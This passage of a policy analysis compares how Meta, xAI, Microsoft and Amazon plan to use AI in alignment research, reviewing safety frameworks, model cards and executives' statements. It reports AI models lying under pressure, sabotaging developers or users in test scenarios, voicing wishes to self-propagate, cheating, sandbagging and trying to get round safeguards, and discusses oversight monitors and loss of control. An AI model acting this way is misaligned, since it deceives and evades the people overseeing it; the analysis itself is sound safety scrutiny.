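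On 22 November, responding to the Riemann proof, Wang wrote the most alarmed statement from anyone in Meta's leadership. He said models were clearly going to be intelligent enough to "automate all of AI research". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* that Wang saw the remaining obstacles as know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as saying it was "equally hard" to imagine control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

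Wang did not say here that Meta hoped to use AI for alignment research, although all of AI research presumably includes it. Instead, he called it "lazy thinking" to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and "the only problem to solve is how to do it safely". He wanted companies to leave the default path and build technology that gives people more agency. People who plan to automate alignment research can easily make the assumption he criticises and ask only how to survive superintelligence. They don't have to, because alignment would still need to be solved if AI developed more slowly.

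After the backlash, Wang pointed to Meta's delay of Muse and to Zuckerberg's position on computing power. He also said Meta was "investing more in safety every day", but gave no amount. By comparison, the published range for Meta's 2026 capital spending is $135 billion to $145 billion.

"Sceptical" is therefore a poor description of Meta's current leaders, though it fitted LeCun. His influence had presumably shrunk even before he left, since Zuckerberg had put Wang at the centre of the company's AI work in June 2025. Wang thinks people could lose control of AI. Zuckerberg lists keeping control of superintelligence among his concerns, but he doubts the usual remedies and trusts competition a great deal. Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, which matches the change in what its leaders say. Given that change, disbelief in the risk can no longer explain why Meta has no plan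 for AI-assisted alignment.

### The co-improvement paper

Two researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, argued for using AI in alignment research. In a December 2025 position paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster propose that developers build AI specifically to do AI research together with people. They argue that this would be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement, which aims to remove people from the process as soon as possible.

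Under their proposal, people and AI would jointly choose a problem, build a benchmark, think of methods, design and run experiments, and analyse the errors, which would suggest the next problem. Safety and alignment research would follow the same cycle. People and AI would "co-develop methods as well as values, and constitutions" (the written principles that a model learns to follow) and test the results together. This goes further than Meta's current practice, in which its own teams write the principles.

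Weston and Foerster's main example is jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. They think jailbreaks work partly because models don't recognise the trick. An AI collaborator could help researchers find a fix. It might sort thousands of successful attacks into types and propose a training method for each. The researchers would decide which proposals were worth testing, and the AI would run the experiments and report where the new model still failed. More speculatively, Weston and Foerster suggest that AI with superhuman skill in the theory of machine learning might make provably safe systems possible.

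To get there, they would measure how well AI collaborates on research and train it to do better, much as developers have done with coding. They argue that people and AI currently have complementary strengths, and that people who take part at every step have more chances to steer. They want this work to start now, before it is "too late". They expect success to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so their approach differs from the autonomous route in how people reach that point.

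Both halves of the argument depend on people still having something to contribute. Alpöge and Claude, for example, produced something together that neither seems likely to have managed alone. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once it does, a person who approves every step may slow the work without understanding it well enough to catch mistakes, and a competitor that removes the person will move faster. They also acknowledge that current AI is susceptible to misalignment, which is a reason to keep people involved but equally a reason to worry about the AI partner, especially if it helps write its successors' values.

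The proposal gives AI a clear role in research and names some problems, but it sets aside no staff or computing power and has no deadline. It relies on human participation to check the AI and offers no method for detecting sabotage or subtly bad work. These omissions are normal for a position paper, which is meant to persuade other researchers.

There is no sign that Meta adopted co-improvement as policy. Weston and Foerster present the argument as their own position and thank colleagues at FAIR for discussions. Neither Meta's framework of April 2026 nor Zuckerberg's August essay mentions co-improvement. Dawn Song, who became Meta's head of AI research in June 2026, used similar language when she said "the goal is not to replace humans" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). But the company's position differs from the paper's on the main question.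 Weston and Foerster call the pursuit of autonomous self-improvement misguided, while Zuckerberg would give it enough computing power to keep up with Meta's rivals.

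## Does xAI have a plan behind its mention of scalable oversight?

xAI does not appear to have published a plan for the scalable oversight mentioned in its framework. The company, which Elon Musk owns through SpaceX, makes the Grok models. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and also trades as SpaceXAI. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, states that its practice on loss of control "centers around scalable model oversight", which sounds like a commitment to using AI in alignment research. At Meta, two researchers argued for using AI this way, but the company's framework does not include their argument.

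### An undefined phrase

Alignment researchers normally use "scalable oversight" to mean using AI to help people judge work they can't reliably judge alone. In xAI's looser wording, "model oversight" could mean oversight of models or oversight by models, and "scalable" could refer to the volume of work instead of its difficulty. For example, a program that scanned ten million Grok conversations a day for threats of violence would cover more than any human team could, but it wouldn't be scalable oversight in the usual sense, because a person could judge any one of those conversations.

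The framework doesn't specify which of these xAI means. The same sentence also lists training against behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and testing AI agents in sealed environments. xAI then describes benchmarks, simulated deployments and monitoring after release. It doesn't name a method of scalable oversight or a model that would do the overseeing, and it mentions no staff or computing power for the work.

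The framework does best on the part of the five-part test about the problem, since xAI defines loss of control clearly. It at most implies a role for AI. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and allows for smaller evaluations after events such as a serious incident, but these lead to more testing and safeguards, not to work on oversight. The framework also offers no way to check an AI overseer. xAI wrote the June text around the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it may have mentioned scalable oversight mainly to show regulators that it has an approach.

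### What xAI added and dropped

xAI had more numbers in its framework when it was a draft. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* came out in February 2025, and xAI lightly revised it later that month without changing the text on loss of control. The first version that xAI adopted, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), followed in August. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced it on 30 December, to comply with a new California law.

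| Version | Numerical limits for loss of control | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (drafts) | Examples only, for lying, power-seeking, self-propagation and corrigibility | – |
| August 2025 | Lying on fewer than half the questions in MASK, an honesty test | Dropped every other limit; added a sycophancy test and a passage calling loss-of-control scenarios "speculative" |
| December 2025 | The same | Added California's definition of catastrophic risk, audits by the staff responsible for each risk, and a review before extensive internal use |
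| June 2026 | None | Added "scalable model oversight" and tests in sealed environments; dropped the limit on lying |

Most of the draft's example limits concerned a model's preferences. Tests of this kind infer from a model's choices how much it values different outcomes, then check whether those values correlate with how much power the outcomes give AI. xAI suggested a correlation below 0 for coercive power, meaning that a model should tend to prefer outcomes that give AI less of it, and a limit of 0.5 for other kinds of power and for the spread of similar AIs. It also suggested a score above 0.2 for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change its values. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed".

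In August and again in December 2025, xAI said it planned to add more thresholds, but it removed the last one instead. Under the June text, xAI will go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", partly by reviewing risk tiers that it doesn't define.

xAI also made some smaller edits. In 2025 it wrote that better hacking skills heighten "the risk of a rogue AI". In the June version of that sentence, they heighten the risk that hostile people will use a model in a cyberattack. The section on loss of control no longer mentions that AIs may develop values misaligned with humanity's interests. xAI dropped two measures it had said it might publish, a survey of what its employees expect from AI and the share of the company's code that its models write. The second was part of the framework's only reference to automated AI R&D.

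### "Speculative" scenarios and "incidental alignment"

Since August 2025, xAI has described the exact scenarios for loss of control as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Its example is a superintelligent system that escapes its developers and wreaks havoc. xAI reasons that such a system would need skills that the company already tracks because criminals could use them too, such as the ability to copy itself across servers.

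It makes sense to track a skill without knowing exactly how it could lead to harm. But tracking only helps if someone has decided in advance how much of the skill is too much, and the June framework sets no such limit. The milder scenarios are also no longer speculative, since OpenAI's agents hacked another company three weeks after the framework took effect.

"Incidental alignment" appears in the part of the framework on misuse. xAI writes that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without safety-specific training data. It says it also trains them to refuse. But refusing malicious requests is only a small part of alignment.

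The effect also seems weak where xAI does claim it. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). According to Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, the model had no meaningful guardrails at launch and still answered a direct question about making sarin, a nerve agent, after xAI announced its safeguards in August.

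### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Stein-Perlman's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published on AI Lab Watch, objects mainly to the August 2025 framework's limit on lying. In one question from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the model the same question without the role. If the two answers differ, the model lied to the tourist.

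Stein-Perlman argues that the test measures whether a model puts its employer's wishes ahead of honesty, which has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model with secret goals could pass by answering both questions truthfully, then wait until people trusted it.

He also thought a limit of 50% was far too high. The limit is looser than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%. A model that lied on 45% and evaded another 40% would meet xAI's limit while answering honestly 15% of the time.

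The limit didn't restrain xAI. At the end of the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman points out that xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the framework, even though the model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this wasn't a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for coding, not as a general assistant. Deleting the limit in June 2026 therefore changed little in practice, but it didn't address the original complaint, because xAI replaced the limit with nothing better.

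Later versions do address some of his other points. He complained that xAI didn't mention models used inside the company. The December text added a review of dangers such as "oversight evasion" before extensive internal use, and the June text requires the risk to be acceptable for developing and using a model as well as for selling it. He found xAI's claims about security implausible and unsupported. xAI now cites recognised security standards and includes insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats it plans for. He also recommended alignment audits, and xAI has since run one, though its framework doesn't require them.

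Stein-Perlman writes in a footnote that developers will probably need powerful AI to "dramatically accelerate AI safety research". By his standard, xAI would eventually need something like a plan for AI-assisted alignment. He doubted that the company had the staff, understanding or will even for less ambitious work.

### What the 2026 model cards show

The best evidence that xAI does some kind of AI oversight is its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April. During training, a language model judged how serious Grok's bad behaviour was, and xAI reduced Grok's reward accordingly. xAI also ran an automated audit like those Anthropic and Meta use, with a tool built on Anthropic's Petri. Both uses of AI belong to the training-and-testing role. If this is what xAI means by scalable oversight, it is using the term for ordinary practice.

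Grok 4.20 mostly did better than earlier models. It lied on 27% of MASK questions, against 43% for Grok 4. In the sabotage scenarios, it acted against xAI in 4% of cases, down from 12%, and against users in 14%, down from 23%. These scenarios involve people doing something highly unethical, such as deliberately flooding a village, so they don't measure everyday disloyalty. Grok 4.20 did worse than earlier models when the operator's standing instructions encouraged misuse. It cooperated in 32% of those cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI says this is because the model got better at following such instructions.

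xAI also asked Grok what it would choose to do without any duties or constraints. Grok's answers expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. This is weak evidence about its goals, since science fiction is full of machines that talk this way. But self-propagation was one of the things the February 2025 draft proposed to measure and limit. Stein-Perlman considered that test no better than MASK, so it might not have told xAI much. It was at least aimed at the right question.

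SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) has no section on an alignment audit, and its section on behaviours consists of an honesty test and a sycophancy test. It also has a section called "R&D enablement", and SpaceXAI lists AI research among the areas where the model has improved. Amazon and Microsoft list automated AI R&D as a danger, while SpaceXAI presents it as a reason to use Grok. At least two of the three R&D enablement tests appear to concern making AI run faster, which is not alignment research.

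### Musk's truth-seeking theory

Musk's theory of what would make AI safe doesn't depend on oversight. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said it would build a good AGI whose purpose was "just trying to understand the universe", Fortune (2023) reported. He explained the theory more fully in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

The argument is that an AI trying to understand the universe would have to exist, be curious and hold accurate beliefs, because a deluded mind only thinks it understands. It would also be curious about how humanity develops, since people are more interesting than rocks. Musk argued that if the AI wiped out humanity, it would gain a tiny increase in the number of robots but lose all the information that humanity carries.

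The main objection is that accurate beliefs don't determine goals. A doctor and a poisoner can agree on how much of a heart drug is fatal. Patel gave the example of physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who made scientific discoveries without becoming people anyone should want to make more powerful. Musk replied that scientists trapped in a system don't necessarily believe in it, and that the Nazis nearly executed the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Patel pointed out that von Braun then helped them. If anything, Musk's reply supports the objection, because it shows that excellent engineering can serve almost any purpose.

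Musk could answer that his theory does supply a goal, curiosity. But then the AI has to find people more interesting than everything else it could make from the same resources, not just more interesting than rocks. Musk expects robots to be dull because they would be identical. Zvi (2026), in the AI newsletter post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't make them different. Stein-Perlman adds that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly curious or robustly honest, and that a curious AI would have a reason to take over, because it could then learn more.

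Musk conceded to Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and said that trying was better than not trying. That is equally true of any other goal a developer might choose.

A more convincing part of the theory is Musk's view that making an AI say things it doesn't believe could lead it to do terrible things. Patel agreed that this made sense, and honest models are also easier to supervise. But a model can have accurate beliefs and still lie about them. In July, Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its rivals, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Three months earlier, xAI had reported that Grok 4.20 contradicted its own beliefs under pressure on more than a quarter of questions.

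Patel also asked Musk about the problem that scalable oversight is supposed to solve. If an AI designs the next SpaceX engine in a way that people can't verify, training could reward it for lying about whether it had done the job properly. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", because nobody can fool physics. A test firing is a good way to find out whether an engine works, but it reveals little about whether the AI described the design truthfully, and it would miss a fault that appears only on the hundredth flight.

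Asked about xAI's technical approach, Musk said the company was working on "debuggers" that would trace a mistake or an attempt at deception back to its origin, if necessary down to single neurons. He praised Anthropic's work on this. This is alignment work, but he described the debuggers as a tool for engineers and gave AI no part in the research. Zvi suspects that Musk would then train models against whatever the debuggers found. That could teach a model to hide its bad reasoning instead of giving it up.

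### Musk on control and speed

Musk does not appear to have said in 2025 or 2026 that AI will solve alignment. He told Patel that people would not control something "vastly more intelligent than humans", and that the most they could do was try to give it the right values. On this view, oversight can only delay the loss of control, so Musk has less reason than OpenAI or Google DeepMind to base a long-term plan on it.

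In August 2026, Musk reportedly told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, calls this senseless, since it shouldn't matter who builds something nobody can control. The remark makes more sense alongside what Musk told Patel. If the first developer can choose the AI's values before control is lost, it matters a great deal who that developer is. But the strategy then depends entirely on the truth-seeking theory. The remark also means that Musk regards loss of control as inevitable, whereas his company's framework calls it speculative.

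Musk's statements on speed are harder to reconcile. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) describes a July interview in which he was philosophical about AI's advance. In September he backed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. He may believe a race is unavoidable and refuse to slow down alone, but still want every company to slow down.

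### Who would do the work

xAI had only a few safety staff in August 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, and it has probably lost most of them since. Two cofounders and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks in early 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reports. Zvi writes that everyone who did xAI's public safety work had gone by February, and quotes a former employee who told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. In Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), a former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety.

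Anonymous former employees may have grievances, and Kim's claims are allegations in a lawsuit. "Zero" also can't be literally true, because somebody at xAI produced the Grok 4.20 audit two months later. But Musk didn't deny that the safety team had gone. He replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that xAI didn't need a "fake department with no power". He also said that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams, though Zvi points out that both do.

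Spreading responsibility can work for routine precautions, such as running a standard test before each release, but scalable oversight is an unsolved research problem that needs people with time to work on it. Apart from the tests in its model cards, xAI does not appear to have published any alignment research since it joined SpaceX.

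## Do Microsoft and Amazon expect AI to help with alignment?

Neither company's safety framework includes using AI for alignment research. Both companies write about AI that does research mainly as a danger to test for, while xAI at least names scalable oversight as its approach to loss of control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's in-house AI division, has written more directly about alignment, but he proposes to avoid building systems that people can't align.

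### Microsoft's scale of autonomy

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, defines "advanced autonomy" as a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks on its own, including AI research and development, and divides it into four levels.

| Level | What the model can do alone | What the rating triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as software tasks that take a person under an hour | Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary rules for responsible AI |
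| Medium | Software tasks worth a few hours of human labour, though it needs a person's help with complex errors or changes in its environment | The same |
| High | A range of general tasks worth several days of labour, including correcting complex errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and mitigations |
| Critical | The whole of AI R&D, at a fraction of the cost of human labour and much faster | Further review and mitigations |

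Microsoft rates a model in two steps. It first screens the model with benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model performs at the frontier, Microsoft tests it in more depth and tries to bring out its full abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or having several agents work together.

The rating affects security and release. For a model rated high, Microsoft encrypts the weights, limits who can access them and aims to keep out most cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders. For a critical model, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. It also has to apply safety mitigations until the model tests as low or medium. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't mitigate enough, it will pause development and deployment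 until it can. It carried this promise over from its 2025 framework, whereas Meta dropped its explicit promise to pause.

By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code on Jan Leike's team at Anthropic. That isn't the same as completing most coding tasks without help, but it is close enough that Microsoft should expect its own models to reach the high level before long.

The rule about mitigations would limit AI-assisted alignment. Suppose Microsoft trained a model that could run alignment experiments for a week unaided and recover from its own mistakes. The model would rate high for autonomy, and Microsoft would have to bring it down to medium before deploying it. At medium, a model needs a person to help it recover from complex errors, so the mitigation would remove much of its usefulness for alignment research.

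Microsoft may not intend anything so strict. It can consider the safeguards around a model when it assesses risk, and it doesn't define "deployment", so a model used only by its own alignment team might not count as deployed. But if internal use doesn't count, the framework would also do less to address automated AI R&D, which would begin inside the company.

### Loss of control without a scale

Microsoft added loss of control to the framework in February 2026, defining it as a model's ability to undermine human control through adaptive, deceptive or self-reinforcing means. The framework sets no levels for it. Microsoft says only that it is researching how to evaluate models for this risk before deployment and how much risk to accept. It says nearly the same about harmful manipulation, its other new category.

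According to Microsoft's change log, the revision followed the completion of the EU's code of practice and of new laws in New York and California, so regulators' expectations are a likely reason for the new category. Meta added loss of control two months later, with checkpoints and example figures that are lenient but give its staff something to measure. Microsoft rates models against capability thresholds and has not yet written any for loss of control, so no model can be rated high for it. Until it does, only the general promise to pause would apply, and Microsoft would have to recognise the risk without an agreed test.

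The framework gives four examples of safety mitigations:

- training models to refuse harmful requests
- documenting a model's abilities, limits and prohibited uses for the people who deploy it
- monitoring for abuse, responding to incidents and fixing what went wrong
- releasing a model in phases, first to trusted users, and studying how people use it.

None of these uses AI for alignment research. Only the first changes how the model behaves, and it is meant to stop people from misusing the model. A model could refuse every question about nerve agents, and so pass, while secretly working against its developers.

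The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), came slightly closer to giving AI an oversight role. It listed "automated monitoring in chain-of-thought outputs" as an example of monitoring, meaning that software reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If that software is a language model looking for signs of deception, this is a simple form of AI oversight, and one that OpenAI relies on heavily. Microsoft left the example out in 2026, and the current framework has no equivalent. The company may well still do this kind of monitoring, since the list was never complete.

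### Humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft AI, which he would lead. He distinguishes containing a system, which means securing and controlling it, from aligning it, which means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. This sense of alignment is narrower than the usual one, since a caring system could still do the wrong task. A superintelligence would keep improving, so people would have to contain and align it continually, and this would apply to every laboratory, start-up and government. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee safety.

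Suleyman proposes building "humanist superintelligence" instead, meaning systems designed for particular problems, mostly confined to one domain, with real limits on their autonomy. He argues that several focused systems would be easier to align and contain than a single general one. His example is medicine, where he reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors solve about 20% at most. Such a system has to know a lot about disease, but it doesn't need to write its own training code or run for weeks without supervision.

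Only the restriction on autonomy is firm. Suleyman treats self-improvement as the main reason superintelligence would be hard to control, but he doesn't promise that Microsoft's systems won't improve themselves. He also doesn't explicitly rule out systems that set their own goals, although the "subordinate" AI he describes would presumably have little freedom to do so.

These systems may also not be very narrow. The first application Suleyman describes is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, act, work and feel supported. That is about as general as today's assistants. MAI-DxO coordinates other models, and general-purpose models can do much of the reasoning in such a system. If those models are misaligned, using them for medicine doesn't align them. Suleyman also concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He thinks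 companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this.

### Would these limits allow an AI alignment researcher?

Suleyman doesn't discuss using AI for alignment research, but parts of his argument could support it. If people have to keep aligning systems smarter than themselves forever, they will probably need help. Alignment research could also be treated as a domain, like medicine. For instance, the Claude agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment had a narrow job with a clear boundary.

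There are two reasons to think it wouldn't fit. First, an AI that is good at changing how models behave could probably also change what they can do, so alignment research is less separate from AI R&D than medicine is. Second, its results would go into the next model. If that model then did alignment research for its successor, Microsoft would have a form of self-improvement, even if people approved every step.

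The limit on autonomy would also slow the research. The agents at Anthropic did well partly because they could try about 150 methods on a problem. If a person spent 20 minutes checking each method before the agents could run it, the checks would take 50 hours. Microsoft could save much of that time by having someone approve the plan once and examine the results at the end. But that person would see less of what the agents did and might miss attempts to cheat, which Anthropic's agents sometimes made.

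Suleyman's limits therefore seem to allow an AI assistant that people supervise closely, but they fit poorly with the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI described in 2023, which would be useful because it would do most of the research itself.

### What Microsoft AI has said since

Suleyman's caution became a pledge in December 2025, when he said Microsoft would not keep developing a system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). He thought this should be obvious to everyone but called it a novel position in the industry.

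On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft set of rules for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and invited comments in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long, concentrates on alignment and human control over superintelligence, and is meant to guide model development from 2027. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

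The second rule matters for oversight because monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. The rule can't guarantee that, but it commits Microsoft to a standard that others can test.

Microsoft also has more alignment work of its own than it once had, because it now trains its own reasoning models as well as being a major investor in OpenAI. Gizmodo quotes Suleyman as saying that Microsoft trained a new one with "absolutely zero distillation", meaning that it didn't use another model to train it. Microsoft presents this mainly as a legal advantage for business customers, but it also means that the new model can't inherit good behaviour from another company's model, so Microsoft has to train it to behave well itself.

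Suleyman was still leading the work as chief executive of Microsoft AI at the start of December 2026. He had shifted his attention to building models that year, when the company reorganised its Copilot assistant. In September he called for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that he thought coordination would require them to tell third parties how capable their models are. Outsiders could then find out that a company had automated its research, even if it had released nothing.

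Two days after the code came out, Suleyman said that AIs are not conscious and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). Someone with that view would probably be uncomfortable with the co-improvement that Weston and Foerster proposed at Meta, in which AI helps to develop the values of later systems, but could still accept AI as a tool that runs experiments people have chosen.

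The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (1 December 2026) quotes him as telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", his most recent and bluntest statement. Applying this rule requires a way to tell whether a model is aligned, and Microsoft's framework doesn't yet have one for loss of control. The rule also leaves open whether people must align the model without help from AI. If AI could help Microsoft align a model that its staff couldn't align alone, the rule would allow Microsoft to build it, so a company that took the rule seriously would have a strong commercial reason to look for such help.

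### Amazon's threshold for automated research

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and was still evaluating models against it in January 2026. The framework sets a single threshold for automated AI R&D. A model crosses it when it can fully replace human researchers in creating and releasing frontier models that are severely dangerous, for example because they speed up work on weapons or cyberattacks.

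This is a very high bar, because the automation has to be complete and the resulting models have to be dangerous. Suppose AI agents let one person do the work of a ten-person research group, and that person only picked the projects. The agents wouldn't have fully replaced human researchers, so they would fall short of Amazon's threshold. They would probably fall short of Microsoft's "critical" level too, but Microsoft would almost certainly rate them "high" and have to act. Amazon has no intermediate level that would require it to act.

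Amazon writes that automating AI R&D could also speed up the development of AI that is "critical for solving global challenges". It doesn't name alignment as one of those challenges.

If a model crosses the threshold, Amazon won't release it to the public until safeguards are in place. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards and review a test of how well they work. There are security measures to stop anyone stealing the weights or removing the guardrails, and safety measures to keep users from drawing out the dangerous ability. Amazon's examples of safety measures include:

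- removing data that could cause unsafe behaviour from the training material
- alignment training
- filters on what users type and what the model answers
- training that makes the model harder for customers to corrupt through fine-tuning
- procedures for responding to incidents.

These measures make most sense against misuse, and Amazon generally defines its thresholds in terms of misuse. They would do less about automated research inside Amazon, because customer-facing filters wouldn't slow down staff who used a model to design its successor.

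The filters and refusals aren't fully reliable either. Before Amazon released Nova Premier, then its most capable model, in 2025, an outside firm gave it 120 prompts about biology that might help someone build a weapon. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limited, exploratory analysis and still judges the model safe to release. The result is a reason not to expect too much from refusals if a model ever crosses one of the thresholds.

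"Alignment training" is the safeguard in Amazon's framework closest to AI-assisted alignment. Amazon says that it uses "automated methods" to meet its design goals, then describes two ordinary techniques, showing a model examples of good answers and training it on human feedback. Domain experts help supply the data. The automation could include AI that writes or grades training examples, which Amazon's researchers have used in separate papers, but the framework doesn't specify this. At most, this safeguard belongs to the training-and-testing role.

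Amazon also lists what it is doing to find new safety measures. It funds university research on "cutting-edge alignment techniques", publishes its own research, and supports a laboratory in San Francisco and a competition, the Trusted AI Challenge. The laboratory and the competition are meant to draw on experts to find promising ways to align its frontier models. Amazon expects people to do this research, but it commits to alignment research more explicitly than Microsoft does in its framework.

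### How Amazon tested its Nova models

Amazon has published two detailed evaluations of models against the threshold. Both used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems in which an AI agent works alone on partly written code with limited computing resources. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same three tasks as the Nova Premier report, so the two models can be roughly compared.

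| Task | Nova Premier (2025) | Nova 2.0 Lite (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent words) are corrupted | Worked out much of the model's structure from error messages, but submitted a version that crashed | Copied the numbers from a smaller model, which failed because the sizes didn't match |
| Make a training program run faster without changing its result | Found several sensible changes but struggled with the settings | Found a valid solution by trial and error |
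| Build a model that predicts missing words, using only a few permitted operations | Got it working, with results no better than the starting point | Kept redesigning the model and left out the training |

Neither report gives an overall RE-Bench score, so the evidence consists of selected examples and the reviewers' judgments. The examples are still fairly convincing, because a model that fails to train the network it has designed can't do the work of a research department. METR, which also commented on the framework while Amazon was writing it, reviewed both models and agreed that neither had crossed the threshold. For Nova Premier, METR rescored the submissions on six tasks and found that every submission either failed to work or did clearly worse than the reference solution.

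Nova Premier was also tested in 100 rounds of simulation. In each round, an AI red-teaming agent invented a scenario, such as a cybersecurity research project, and several copies of the model had to cooperate or compete to complete it. A panel of AI judges scored their behaviour from −2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe), looking for problems such as unsafe tool use and attempts to get round safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents for review, compared with 17.4% for the earlier Nova Pro. They flagged at least one problem in 56% of Nova Premier's scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro.

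Here AI both creates and grades the tests, which is the training-and-testing role. This is Amazon's clearest use of AI for something like alignment in these documents.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the rate rose because Nova Premier can handle more complex interactions. They add that none of the flagged behaviour crossed Amazon's critical thresholds. The AI judge may have flagged some behaviour wrongly, so the true rates may be lower. But the thresholds offer only weak reassurance, because they measure what a model can do. A model could try to get round its safeguards in every scenario and still stay below the threshold for automated AI R&D because it was a poor researcher.

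METR looked separately for early signs of sabotage, cheating or strategic deception in the research scenarios and found none. It noted that Amazon's content filters had been running during the tests and recommended repeating some tests with the filters off. Otherwise it would be hard to rule out "sandbagging", in which a model appears less able than it is.

The 2026 report partly addresses this concern. METR writes that Amazon gave it information to help rule out a serious underestimate of Nova 2.0 Lite's abilities. Amazon also told METR enough to put an upper limit on how long it had used the model internally before release. That limit matters because a model could speed up AI research during that period, when Amazon's threshold for public release has no effect. Krishna and colleagues list multi-agent tests among their methods but report no results from these tests for automated AI R&D,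 so it is unclear whether the rise in flagged behaviour continued.

In both reports, Amazon's researchers also warn of a danger that the framework leaves out, which is that if misaligned AI systems begin to speed up their own development, this could enable "covert sabotage". They give this as a reason to measure AI systems' research ability, but they don't discuss how a company could use an AI researcher safely.

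### The two companies compared

Both companies fall well short of a plan, and for the most part they fall short in the same places.

| Part of the test | Microsoft's 2026 framework and Suleyman's essay | Amazon's framework and Nova reports |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Loss of control, defined but not yet measured, and the containment and alignment of a self-improving superintelligence | Mostly misuse, and automated research that produces dangerous models; the reports add sabotage |
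| Role for AI | None in alignment research | AI agents and judges in some safety tests, but none in alignment research |
| Resources | A superintelligence team, with no stated share for alignment | University grants, a laboratory and a competition, with no amounts |
| Date or trigger | Two levels of autonomy that trigger review and mitigations | One threshold that triggers safeguards before public release |
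| Check | None for alignment work by AI | Outside review of research ability, but nothing for alignment work by AI |

Microsoft has the better statement of the problem, from Suleyman. It is the same problem that led OpenAI to propose an automated alignment researcher. Amazon has published better evidence, describing what its models did on research tasks and letting METR examine the transcripts. Microsoft's framework has a more useful scale but does not report where any model falls on it.

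Both companies' frameworks treat an AI's ability to do research as a hazard to measure and then restrict. That is reasonable for a model that customers can use, since Amazon can't know what they would do with that ability. It is less helpful for a model used only inside the company, where the same ability could speed up dangerous work or help align the next model, depending on what staff assigned it and how well they could check the results. Neither framework has rules for choosing what to assign it.

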